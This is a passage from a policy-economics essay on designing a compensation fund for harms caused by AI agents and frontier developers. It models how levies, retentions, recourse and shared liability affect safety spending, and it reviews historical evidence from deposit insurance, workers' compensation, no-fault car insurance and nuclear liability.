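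Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells this kind of insurance, and several of the report's other contributors work for insurers and brokers. They would gain if customers had to buy more cover and audits. That is a reason to ask for evidence that audited firms cause fewer losses before a fund gives them large discounts, though it doesn't make the formula wrong.

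Insurers offer discounts of up to about 40 percent for good engineering reports on nuclear plants and up to 25 percent for strong cybersecurity. These discounts are modest compared with the range of the FDIC's initial rates, which are more than six times as high for the riskiest banks as for the safest. An AI fund could start with similarly modest differences and widen them as its claims data improved.

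A developer's contribution could not simply copy insurers' prices, because a company's insurance may cover damage to the company itself, whereas a fund would pay only third parties. For example, an agent that often deleted its own users' files but never touched anyone else's would be expensive to insure but would cost the fund nothing.

### Open-weight models, small firms and deployers

The developer of an open-weight model cannot count the actions other people's agents take with it, so it would pay nothing under a levy on agent actions. A fee charged at release would make it contribute, but a $1 million fee that a large technology company could easily afford could stop a university from releasing any models.

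Charging whoever runs the model seems fairer. If a cloud company offers an open-weight model as a service, it can count the agents' actions and pay the same rate as a developer that runs its own model. This would miss people who run the model themselves, on their own computers or rented machines. If they accounted for 20 percent of all agent actions and their actions were as risky as everyone else's, the paying firms would have to contribute 25 percent more to cover the harm than if everyone paid.

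Small firms would have more trouble with audits than with a levy on use. A $100,000 audit would cost a firm with $1 million in revenue 10 percent of that revenue, but a firm with $10 billion only 0.001 percent. The fund could let small firms skip the audit and pay a standard rate based on their agents' permissions. It should not exempt them from contributing, since a start-up with $200,000 can deploy an agent that causes a $3 million loss.

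Developers and deployers control different parts of the risk. The developer trains and tests the model, while the deployer decides whether to let it delete live data or spend money. The fund could therefore set the developer's rate by test results and charge the deployer extra for dangerous permissions. Both charges would be easiest to collect through the developer's or cloud company's bill, because there are far fewer of those companies than deployers.

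The fund would also need to record both the developer and the firm using the model for each incident. If it blamed only the developer, a popular model would look dangerous merely because many careless firms used it. *Whose Risks Count?* identifies both parties from each incident's record and the articles cited in it, rather than from the databases' own labels.

### How much to charge above expected losses

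Even a fund that measures risk perfectly has to collect more than it expects to pay. A simulation of the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposed set of payment rules for work done by agents, illustrates why. Under these rules, an agent's fee stays in a protected account until the work passes a check. If the agent needs to handle the user's money, an underwriter can sell coverage to the user and require a deposit from the agent's provider.

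*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 5,000 such jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. When the underwriter charged exactly its expected losses, 45 percent of users bought cover and users' total losses fell by 61 percent, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. With a 10 percent margin, it ended with a surplus of $3,419. With a 100 percent margin, only 13 percent of users bought cover, and users' total losses fell by 24 percent.

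Hua and colleagues correctly conclude that an underwriter needs a margin to survive, but the simulated underwriter's debt was due to chance. It knew the true risk of every job, so by charging premiums equal to expected losses, it would have broken even on average over many runs. But an underwriter with no margin and no savings can easily fall into debt in any single run.

Misjudging the risk did far more damage. In the most extreme version, the underwriter failed to detect any risk and so offered cover for free. About 82 percent of users took it, and the underwriter lost $67,483. A fund could likewise be popular with its members because it charges them too little.

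The researchers did not try to match real failure rates, so a 10 percent margin is not a recommendation for an AI fund. The simulation covers only people who chose to hire an agent, not third parties. Three of the seven researchers work for t54.ai and Virtuals, companies with an interest in systems for paying agents.

### Voluntary or compulsory membership

In the simulation, a higher margin drives away buyers because they can refuse to buy. A voluntary fund would face adverse selection because developers could likewise refuse to join.

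Suppose that five developers have expected claims of $2 million, $4 million, $6 million, $8 million and $10 million a year. The fund charges all members the same amount, and each developer will pay up to 25 percent more than its own expected claims:

| Round | Contribution per member | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 million | The $2 million and $4 million developers |
| 2 | $8 million | The $6 million developer |
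| 3 | $9 million | Nobody |

The two riskiest developers remain in the fund. It no longer covers the other three, which account for $12 million of the $30 million in expected claims.

Risk-based contributions would keep more developers in the fund, but not all of them. If the fund could tell only that the first two developers were safer than the last three, it would start by charging the safer group $3 million each and the riskier group $8 million each. The developers with expected claims of $2 million and $6 million would still leave. The fund would keep three members instead of two and cover $22 million of the expected claims.

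Developers would pay into the fund because membership would relieve them of claims they would otherwise face. If the fund could recover its payments from the responsible developer, a solvent developer would gain little by joining. All developers, including the risky ones, might then stay out. A fund meant mainly to protect victims therefore needs compulsory membership more than ordinary insurance does.

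Making the contributions compulsory would not make them fair. If each of the five developers had to pay $6 million, the safest would pay three times its expected claims and be unable to leave the fund. It would need a right to appeal its rate to someone independent of the fund.

A law might not have to force every developer to join a fund directly. CSIS points out that oil tankers need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. When the United States and its allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply. Cloud companies could similarly refuse to run agents whose developers or deployers had not contributed. They would probably do so only if the law required it, since they would otherwise lose those customers to competitors.

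## How a fund changes what a developer spends on safety

A fund that pays every victim in full could still leave the public worse off if moral hazard leads to more disasters. The strength of that effect depends on what the developer still has to pay. The model below calculates the effect for a single developer. Its numbers are invented, so the comparisons between cases are more informative than the amounts.

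### One developer and one possible disaster

Suppose that a developer spends *x* million dollars a year on safety, and that its chance of causing a disaster in any year is

chance = 0.10 × e^(−*x*/50)

If it spends nothing, the chance is 10 percent. Each extra $1 million removes about 2 percent of whatever chance remains, so the first million does more good than the hundredth. The disaster would do $10 billion of harm to third parties. The developer is liable for all of it but can pay only $2 billion. It cares only about money, so it chooses *x* to minimize

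*x* + chance × *L*

where *L* is the loss, in millions of dollars, that it would bear.

Another $1 million of safety saves the developer 2 percent of its expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by *L*. That is worth paying for as long as the expected loss is above $50 million, because 2 percent of $50 million is $1 million. The developer therefore stops when the chance has fallen to 50/*L*, which happens at

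*x* = 50 × ln(*L*/500)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *L* is 500 or less, it spends nothing.

A developer that could pay the whole $10 billion would spend about $150 million a year on safety, and its chance of disaster would be 0.5 percent. That level of spending is also best for society, because any further $1 million would prevent less than $1 million of expected harm. The developer in the example can lose only $2 billion, so it spends $69 million and its chance of disaster is 2.5 percent. Disasters are therefore five times as likely, and each one leaves victims with $8 billion in uncompensated losses.

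If a fund pays for all the harm in return for a flat annual fee, the developer owes the same fee whether it spends $150 million on safety or nothing, so it spends nothing. The fund compensates victims in full, but they suffer four times as many disasters as they would without it.

A retention prevents this. If the fund pays only for losses above $2 billion, the developer again has $2 billion to lose and spends $69 million on safety. It is no more careful than it would be without the fund, but victims now receive the full $10 billion.

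To do better, the fund has to charge for the risk it has taken on. Its expected annual payout is the chance of disaster times $8 billion. If the developer's contribution rises by 50 cents for every extra dollar of expected payout, the developer behaves as though it had $6 billion to lose and spends $124 million on safety. If the contribution rises dollar for dollar, it spends $150 million, as it would if it could pay for everything itself.

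| Arrangement | Safety spending per year | Yearly chance of disaster | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fund, developer can pay everything | $150 million | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| No fund, developer can pay $2 billion | $69 million | 2.5% | $2 billion |
| Fund pays everything for a flat fee | $0 | 10% | $10 billion |
| Fund pays above $2 billion for a flat fee | $69 million | 2.5% | $10 billion |
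| The same, but the contribution tracks half of the excess risk | $124 million | 0.8% | $10 billion |
| The same, but the contribution tracks all of the excess risk | $150 million | 0.5% | $10 billion |

Charging for risk would also cost the developer less than a flat fee that covered the fund's costs. With the flat fee, it would pay $69 million for safety, $50 million in expected losses of its own and $200 million to the fund, or $319 million a year. If the contribution tracked all of the excess risk, it would pay $150 million for safety, $10 million in expected losses and $40 million to the fund, or $200 million a year. With no fund, it would pay only $119 million because the victims would bear the rest of the losses, so it would stay out of either fund if it could.

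The amounts depend heavily on the formula. If it took four times as much spending to get the same reduction in risk, a developer with $10 billion to lose would spend $322 million a year, and one with $2 billion to lose would spend nothing.

### Retention and recourse

In this model, the size of the retention strongly affects how much the developer spends on safety, although CSIS thought the order of the layers mattered more than the amounts. With a flat fee and a $1 billion retention, the developer spends $35 million on safety and its chance of disaster is 5 percent. With the $500 million retention that CSIS mentioned, it spends nothing.

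Setting the same retention for every firm would also affect rich and poor firms very differently. A developer that could pay the whole $10 billion would spend $150 million on safety without a fund. If a fund took over everything above $2 billion for a flat fee, that developer would cut its safety spending to $69 million. The same rule would not reduce safety spending by a developer that has only $2 billion. The retention should therefore rise with what the firm can pay, at least until the fund can measure risk well enough to charge for it.

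Recourse has much the same effect as a retention, but the fund pays victims first and then recovers the money from the developer. If the fund can recover everything the developer owns, the developer has as much to lose as before. If the fund expects to recover only half of the developer's $2 billion, because lawsuits are slow and assets disappear, safety spending falls to $35 million.

Recourse can also raise safety spending more than a retention can if the fund uses it only against careless firms. Suppose the fund pays for everything but recovers what it can from any developer that spent less than $110 million on safety. A developer that spends $110 million owes nothing after a disaster. Its best alternative is to spend $69 million and face an expected bill of $50 million, for a total of $119 million. It therefore meets the standard, and its chance of disaster falls to 1.1 percent. If the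 standard were $150 million, the developer would go back to spending $69 million because the total would be lower than the cost of compliance. The fund would have to choose the standard carefully and check that the money bought real precautions.

### Making rivals pay the excess

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer of the most advanced models causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, all the other such developers should have to pay the rest. This would give competitors a reason to watch each other. The idea comes from US state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover the policies of a failed insurer.

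Friedman prefers an exhaustion threshold, under which the other firms owe nothing until the responsible firm has paid all it can. In the model, this threshold is the $2 billion retention, and it keeps the developer's safety spending at $69 million. Unlike a fixed amount, an exhaustion threshold adjusts to each firm's wealth.

Friedman worries, however, that this rule might destroy a firm that was close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its staff and technology. The threshold could instead be a fixed sum, a percentage of what the firm can pay, or left to a public official to decide. But these risks seem a weak reason to lower it. A firm that has just caused a catastrophe is not an obvious one to protect for the sake of its safety work, and a government that wanted to save the research could do so without sparing the shareholders. If the threshold were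 lowered anyway, Friedman would treat the other firms' payments as loans for the responsible firm to repay, which amounts to recourse.

Each developer's share of the cost of a disaster would depend on its risk, which a formula would estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. A less risky firm would owe less when a competitor caused a disaster, which could be a strong incentive. If five developers each have a 2.5 percent chance of disaster a year and each owes $2 billion for any of the others, each expects to pay $200 million a year for its competitors' failures. Cutting its share by a tenth would save it $20 million a year. But none of the three measures depends on how careful a firm is. A developer that hired a night shift to watch its tests would still owe the same share, because the hiring would change none of them. To reward that decision, the formula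 would need to include the results of safety tests or audits.

The most original part of the proposal is mutual monitoring. Suppose four peers share the $8 billion that the developer cannot pay after a disaster, so each owes $2 billion. If the developer cuts its annual chance of disaster from 2.5 percent to 0.5 percent, each peer saves an average of 2 percent of $2 billion, or $40 million a year. Together they save $160 million a year, while the extra safety costs about $80 million. They would have good reason to press the developer to be careful, or even to help pay for the safety measures.

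Friedman expects developers to share tools for detecting dangerous behavior, agree on safety practices and outside audits, and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have. If some developers became more reckless because others would pay for their disasters, their peers would have even more reason to stop them. This would work only if courts held developers liable. If victims of the example developer won only half the time, it would spend $35 million on safety, and its chance of disaster would double to 5 percent. If they never won, its peers would owe nothing and have no reason to watch it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would help by making developers strictly liable for harm on this scale.

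### Would rivals really police each other?

Each peer has little reason to pay for the developer's safety work alone, but all of them would gain by sharing the cost. When the developer's chance of disaster is 2.5 percent, each peer expects to lose $50 million a year. Another $1 million of safety spending at the developer would cut that loss by 2 percent, or $1 million. A peer that paid the full amount would only break even, while the other three would each save $1 million without paying. If the developer and its four peers split the cost equally, each would pay $200,000 to save $1 million. All five would gain, but each would gain more if the others paid its share.

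Five firms can probably reach an agreement more easily than 500, since each would notice if another had not paid. Still, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout doubts that shared liability is enough to make firms police themselves. US reactor owners had to cover one another's excess losses from 1975, but they set up an effective body to police themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

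Trade secrets are another obstacle. A developer can try a competitor's public model, but the July break-in at Hugging Face came from an internal test, which competitors could not see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this problem in its model of competition between AI firms, where a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. A peer might learn of a danger only after the disaster had happened. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI labs disclose too little about their testing and safeguards for outsiders to verify their safety claims.

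The member firms could hire one inspector to visit them all and report only a grade or a list of required repairs. This would protect most secrets and cost less than having each firm inspect the other four. It would also turn mutual monitoring into something like ordinary supervision, and the inspector would need the power to punish a firm that refused to make repairs.

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. US courts judge many such agreements by the "rule of reason," which weighs harm to competition against benefits. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably pass this test, but suggests that the law creating the scheme explicitly exempt it. Developers could probably share a tool for detecting dangerous behavior without hurting customers, but a broad exemption would be risky. An agreement to delay new models might make AI safer but also keep prices high, and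 large firms could adopt rules that only they could afford. A public body should approve the rules, and the exemption should not cover agreements on prices or customers.

### The race between developers

A careful developer may lose business to a careless one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a firm losing market share because it delays a model for more testing and its competitors do not. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm might prefer that all of them slow down, but any firm that did so alone would lose out. The firms' leaders seem to feel this pressure. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development within a few days of one another.

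Competition between developers reduces safety spending in the model. Suppose that every $1 million of safety work also delays products enough to lose $1 million in profits to a competitor, doubling the cost of safety. Even if the developer's contribution to the fund tracks all of the excess risk, it spends $115 million on safety instead of $150 million, and its chance of disaster is 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent. A rule that delayed every developer equally would remove much of this extra cost, because no developer would gain customers from the delay.

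To estimate how much of the problem comes from the race, the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs on the way from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs hurry because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 percent.

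Liability and risk-based contributions act on only one of those forces, because they make a lab pay for more of the danger but do not shrink the prize. When Gan removes the two forces in both orders and averages the results, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the labs start with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, it accounts for 44 percent. That would leave a substantial part of the danger for liability to reduce, but the labs would still be racing.

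These percentages are model results, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose a contest strength that made the racing labs put half of their computing power into research, so the prize's importance is partly built into the model. The model's catastrophe destroys the labs' own businesses, so no industry fund could pay for it, and it is only loosely comparable to a $10 billion disaster.

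Gan also finds that raising every lab's safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent, a much smaller reduction than slowing down achieves. If that is even roughly right, a fund that gave discounts for safety budgets but ignored hasty releases would miss the larger source of risk. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, similarly provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

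### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance creates moral hazard too, but an insurer can inspect the firm, raise its premium or insist on safeguards. Trout's December 2025 article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, offers a framework for predicting whether the moral hazard or the insurer's controls will have the larger effect. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.

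The first step is to ask what keeps firms from being careful enough before they buy insurance. If they already take the right amount of care, insurance can only make things worse. For AI developers, Trout finds several problems:

- Safety research costs a lot at the start, and competitors can copy the results.
- Firms are racing for market share.
- One firm's disaster could ruin the reputation of the whole industry, so each firm can rely on the others to protect it.
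- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and the one who most underestimates a danger may be the first to release a dangerous product.

Being judgment-proof, or unable to pay full damages, is a less important reason for underspending on safety than one might expect. Trout estimates that a company can insure commercially against at most about $20 billion in losses, and thinks that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, while many start-ups could not. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. In the model, a giant company already stands to lose the full $10 billion, so if it still spends less than $150 million on safety, making it liable for more money will not help much.

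The second step is to ask whether the insurer will do enough to prevent losses to outweigh the moral hazard it creates. Trout expects the most effort when a specialized insurer covers a few large firms against very large losses. A mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, should do even more, because the policyholders keep what they save by preventing losses. Strict liability also helps, because under a negligence rule an insurer can sometimes save money by helping a client hide evidence of carelessness, without improving safety.

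Trout therefore recommends requiring only a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and to buy it from someone other than their own subsidiaries. In the model, a policy priced exactly according to risk and covering the $2 billion above what the developer can pay would raise safety spending from $69 million to $104 million and halve the chance of disaster to 1.25 percent. But Trout expects few sellers of cover above $500 million without a mutual or a joint company of insurers.

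Exact pricing is also difficult. Trout concedes that insurers may have to rely on crude measures such as the size of a company's operations. Those could discourage a developer from running as many risky agents, but they would not reward it for running each one more carefully. An insurer could partly make up for this by refusing to cover firms without particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they require a second proof of identity at login. A compulsory AI fund could not turn developers away, but a regulator could stop them from operating until they had the safeguards.

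Trout expects the worst moral hazard from national compensation funds that depend on a flat tax, and gives the US oil spill fund as an example. The flat-fee case in the model supports this, but the example is less convincing because oil companies are also liable for their own spills, usually up to a limit.

### Reputation, regulation and bailouts

A company can lose customers after a disaster as well as pay damages. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites several empirical studies that found the reputational risk of a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they might lose. If the developer in the model would also lose $1 billion in profits from departing customers, which no fund would repay, it would spend $35 million on safety even if the fund charged it a flat fee and paid all the victims. The table's figure of zero is therefore too low for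 any company with customers to lose. A fund that settled claims quietly would weaken this pressure, which is another reason for it to publish its findings.

The threat of bankruptcy can make a developer more careful or less. Owners who expect large profits later have more to lose than the $2 billion their company could pay today, so they may be more careful than the model predicts. But a start-up running out of money may worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. Trout suspects that many AI start-ups are in that position.

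The model also assumes that all safety work saves the developer money. But some of it uncovers dangers, and a written record of a danger can later help a plaintiff. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and concludes that government or independent experts need to check their work beforehand. Limiting recourse to careless firms has this drawback, since a developer might avoid a test whose results could count against it. The fund could reduce the problem by treating a developer as having met the standard if it looked for a danger, reported it and acted on it.

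Regulation can set a minimum level of precaution that does not depend on what the developer stands to lose. If the law in the example required precautions costing $100 million a year, the chance of disaster would be about 1.4 percent even if the fund paid for everything and charged a flat fee. The fund would then only have to compensate victims, and a crude levy would reduce safety much less. But a regulator would have to know which precautions were worth requiring.

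Expecting a government bailout, by contrast, would lead a developer to spend less on safety. If the developer expected the government to cover half of its $2 billion loss, it would cut its safety spending from $69 million to $35 million. Trout thinks a bailout is becoming more likely as governments come to see AI as vital to the economy and national security, although a disaster might lead to a harsh crackdown. A fund could make bailouts less tempting, because the government would not have to rescue the company to get its victims paid.

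## What happened to safety when other industries pooled their losses

In the model, a fund with a flat fee drives safety spending to zero because the developer cares only about money. Real firms may respond less strongly, or not at all. Economists have looked for the effect in banks, workplaces and cars, and their main difficulty is finding a fair comparison. For example, countries often adopt deposit insurance because their banks are already in trouble, so some of the failures that follow would have happened without it. The more convincing studies compare members of a pool with similar firms outside it, at the same time and in the same place.

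### Insured and uninsured banks in the same towns

Between 1907 and 1917, eight US states passed laws to insure deposits at the banks they chartered. National banks, which had federal charters, could not join. Two banks on the same street could therefore lend to the same farmers while only one had insured deposits, which made these laws close to an experiment on the effects of deposit insurance.

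*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) uses the balance sheets of 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks from 1900 to 1920. It measures how insured banks changed after insurance began, then subtracts the change at national banks in the same state and the usual difference between state and national banks in the region. The remainder should be the effect of the insurance.

Insured banks gained about 31 percent more deposits and 25 percent more loans than they otherwise would have, but they also became more fragile. As a share of assets, their cash fell by 3.5 percentage points and their capital, the owners' own money, fell by 2.6 points. Nearby national banks became more cautious on both measures.

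The timing supports the view that insurance caused the change. Nebraska and South Dakota passed laws in 1909 that did not take effect until 1911 and 1916. If a local boom had produced both the laws and the growth, state banks should have pulled ahead in 1909, but they did so only once the funds were active.

Depositors at insured banks stopped paying attention to risk. Uninsured banks with little capital or many risky loans lost deposits to safer ones, but the same weaknesses had almost no effect on deposits at insured banks.

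Most of the extra growth came from counties where the First World War had raised the value of the local crops. Insured banks there lent heavily on the assumption that prices would stay high. Before the war, the effect on cash was about a ninth as large, though the effect on capital was nearly the same. This suggests that carelessness grows during a boom, which is a concern for anyone designing an AI fund because AI developers are in a very large one.

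Crop prices collapsed in 1920. The state insurance schemes collapsed over the following decade, and nearly all of them left depositors with losses.

The study is limited because it infers risk from balance sheets that end in 1920, before most of the failures, and has no data on the interest rates banks paid. Calomiris and Jaremski cite a working paper in which Aldunate used a similar method on three pairs of states and found faster deposit growth but no increase in risk or failures. They reply that Aldunate compared only one year before insurance with one year after. That objection seems fair, since the effects they estimate grow over time.

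Deposit insurance was voluntary for state banks in Kansas, so some joined the scheme and others under the same regulator did not. Wheelock and Wilson (1994), in *Can Deposit Insurance Increase the Risk of Bank Failure?*, report that 94 insured banks and 28 uninsured state banks failed between September 1920 and September 1926. The failure rate among insured banks was twice that of uninsured banks.

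That ratio could reflect moral hazard, adverse selection or both, because weak banks had the most reason to join. Wheelock and Wilson studied 259 banks, of which 47 failed. Insured banks had less capital in every year they examined (15.0 percent of assets in 1926, against 17.2 percent for uninsured banks), and banks with less capital failed more often. After Wheelock and Wilson accounted for such differences and for the period, insurance itself had no statistically significant effect on failure. Insured banks apparently failed more because they had less capital, but this result doesn't show whether insurance led them to hold less.

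Their follow-up, *Explaining Bank Failures* (1995), added a measure of how efficiently each bank was run and found that membership in deposit insurance did raise the probability of failure. An earlier article on Kansas, *Regulation and bank failures*, found the highest failure rates in the counties with the worst farm distress and the most insured banks. County averages are weaker evidence, since banks in risky counties may have been more eager to join.

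Calomiris and Jaremski found that deposit insurance changed banks' behavior less in Kansas, where it was voluntary, than in Nebraska and South Dakota, where it was compulsory. This goes against the usual advice about membership, since adverse selection should make a voluntary scheme look worse. Their explanation is that strong banks in Kansas could leave, so risky banks had fewer careful banks to subsidize them. The Kansas comparison suggests that reckless developers would take advantage of an AI fund that made membership compulsory and charged everyone the same rate.

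Kansas also had trouble keeping its members once they had to pay for losses. From 1921 the fund's losses exceeded its income every year. Several banks withdrew and refused to pay further premiums, and in 1926 the state supreme court ruled that a departing bank had to give up only the bonds it had deposited as security. By 1927 fewer than a tenth of eligible banks remained in the fund. Depositors in failed member banks lost an average of 29 percent of their insured money. The shipowners' rule that former members still owe their share would have stopped banks from avoiding losses by leaving, but only if the courts had enforced it.

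### Deposit insurance across countries

The early US schemes were small, local and badly funded, so they may be a poor guide to modern ones. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache, in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. Countries with explicit deposit insurance tended to have more banking crises, after allowing for other causes. The effect was stronger where the insurance covered more, where governments had freed banks to set their own interest rates, and where legal and political institutions were weak.

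An AI fund would probably have two of the features that made schemes do worse, collecting money in advance and being run by the government. These features may do harm because depositors who can see a pool of public money think they can stop watching their banks.

The evidence that deposit insurance does harm on average is shaky. In *Deposit Insurance Around the Globe*, Kane and Demirguc-Kunt (2001) acknowledge that a simple yes-or-no measure of insurance is only weakly significant. They also cite work by Eichengreen and Arteta in which the result does not hold when that measure is used and developed countries are excluded. Kane and Demirguc-Kunt reply that how the insurance is designed matters more than whether it exists. In countries with strong institutions, the harm was not statistically significant.

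A more basic problem, which Klueh raises, is that countries that choose explicit insurance differ from those that do not. After correcting for this, Klueh found that insurance had a moderate effect on the chance of a crisis and, if anything, lowered it. The cross-country evidence is therefore a good reason to worry about badly designed insurance, but it does not show that insurance in general makes banks fail.

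The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 allowed a better test. *How does deposit insurance affect bank risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2014) followed 4,109 banks in 96 countries from 2004 to 2009. It classified countries by the deposit insurance they had in 2003, so that emergency guarantees issued during the crisis could not distort the comparison.

Their main measure of safety, the z-score, adds a bank's average profit to its capital, both as a share of assets, and divides the total by how much its profits vary. It roughly measures how large a shock the bank could absorb. Before the crisis, z-scores were about 38 percent lower in countries with insurance than in otherwise similar countries without it. During the crisis they were about 25 percent higher, but over the whole period the harm outweighed the benefit.

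The researchers then asked whether supervision made a difference. They scored each country's bank supervisors on 14 legal powers, such as replacing a bank's managers or stopping its dividends, and looked at how far bank shares fell on the stock market's worst days:

| | Supervisors with stronger powers | Supervisors with weaker powers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | Insurance had no clear effect | With insurance, shares fell 0.6 percentage points more |
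| During the crisis | With insurance, shares fell 1.2 percentage points less | Insurance had no clear effect |

Insurance did no measurable harm in the first group or good in the second, which is encouraging for a fund whose regulator can act. The study's main weakness is that it counts a country as insured only if it also repaid depositors in full the last time a bank failed, so it partly compares generous schemes with less generous ones. The score also records the powers that supervisors had on paper, whether or not they used them.

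How much of this applies to AI depends on why insured banks take risks. Deposit insurance removes the everyday threat that worried customers will withdraw their money. Third parties harmed by AI agents never had that leverage. The owner of a hijacked account could not have punished OpenAI beforehand by moving to a safer developer, so compensating the owner does not reduce scrutiny of developers. Any moral hazard would have to come from weaker liability, and a fund that can recover its payouts from those responsible might weaken liability very little.

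The benefit of deposit insurance may not carry over either, since an AI fund has no bank runs to prevent. The bank studies give reason for caution about flat-rate guarantees, but they cannot show how much less careful a fund would make AI developers.

### Workplaces, cars and vaccines

Workers' compensation is in some ways a closer comparison, because it changed what firms owed to people they had hurt. Before the 1910s, an injured American worker usually had to prove the employer was negligent, and many got little or nothing. The new state laws made employers pay limited compensation for nearly every workplace injury, whoever was at fault.

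Price Fishback's 1987 article *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* compared coal-mining deaths across states as they changed their laws in the early twentieth century. Death rates rose after workers' compensation replaced negligence. Fishback argues that because miners worked far apart underground, often for pay by the ton, owners found it cheaper to pay compensation for accidents than to supervise everyone. Miners could also expect some money even if their own haste had caused the injury. States also changed their mining regulations in these years, so the effect of the liability rule is hard to isolate.

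Factories seem to have become safer instead. James Chelius found in the 1970s that deaths from machinery fell after states adopted workers' compensation. A factory owner can put a guard on a machine once and protect everyone who uses it, whereas a mine owner would have had to watch each miner. An AI developer looks more like the factory owner in this respect, since it can restrict what an agent may do before releasing it to thousands of customers, though a developer of open-weight models is closer to the mine owner.

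Later evidence is more favorable. In studies published in 1989 and 1990, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi combined records of job deaths with survey data on workers and compared states with more and less generous benefits. Their estimates imply that US job deaths would have been between a fifth and a third higher without workers' compensation. The main weakness is that no state had abolished the system, so they had to extrapolate from differences among existing benefit levels. States with generous benefits may also have been stricter about safety in other ways.

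Trout credits insurers with part of the improvement. Once employers were clearly liable, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by 50 percent between 1926 and 1945. But there is no comparison group. Machines, unions and the mix of jobs also changed over those two decades, so some of the fall would surely have happened anyway.

No-fault car insurance weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, whereas workers' compensation strengthened it, although the two reforms might look alike. Workers' compensation made employers pay for accidents that had previously cost them nothing. Under no-fault, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, and the law restricts lawsuits against the driver who caused the crash, so a careless driver owes less than before.

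Researchers disagree about whether no-fault car insurance has caused deaths. In *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (2001), J. David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss compared US states from 1982 to 1994 and found higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault, after allowing for the possibility that a state's accident record had influenced its choice of law. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied all the states from 1970 to 1998 and, in a 2003 working paper, estimated that no-fault increased deaths by around 6 percent. They also found that deaths increased as a result of more people buying car insurance of any kind.

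David Loughran's 2001 RAND study found no statistically significant effect of no-fault auto insurance on fatal accidents or other signs of careless driving. The effect is hard to measure, partly because only a minority of states adopted no-fault, mostly between 1971 and 1976. The oil shock and the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour also changed how people drove during that period. With so few states, the result depends heavily on which years a researcher includes and how the statistical model handles them.

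A large effect on drivers would be surprising, because a reckless driver still risks injury, prison and a higher premium. An AI developer's managers are in no physical danger when an agent deletes a stranger's records, so removing their company's liability might matter more. For that reason, I would not treat the null result for cars as reassurance about AI.

No study seems to have examined whether protection from lawsuits made vaccine makers less careful. The closest evidence concerns investment. Amy Finkelstein's 2004 article *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* examined three US policies that made particular vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 law that created the main injury program. Companies began about 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines for the diseases affected, but the number of trials doesn't measure how carefully they made existing vaccines. Regulators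 also license vaccines and inspect the factories, so manufacturers had to meet safety standards whatever they owed in court. AI developers have no equivalent licensing system.

### Nuclear plants

Economists' estimates of the value of the liability cap in the Price-Anderson Act vary widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the cap, as amended in 1988, was worth about $22 million a year to each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in its 2008 report on nuclear power.

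The highest estimate is more than 35 times the lowest because the estimates depend on the chance of accidents far worse than any the United States has had. None of the three estimates measures safety. A subsidy of $600,000 a year would probably not change how anyone runs a reactor, while one of $22 million might, but nobody has observed the same reactors with and without the cap.

American Nuclear Insurers sends specialized engineers to inspect the plants it covers and make recommendations to the owners. Reactor owners also have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry set up INPO after Three Mile Island to police itself. INPO conducts its own inspections and spreads good practice among the plants.

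INPO has real power over its members. Trout, drawing on a book by Joseph Rees, describes a utility that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI inspection body would need a similar way to bypass a developer's managers, since they may be the ones ignoring the problem.

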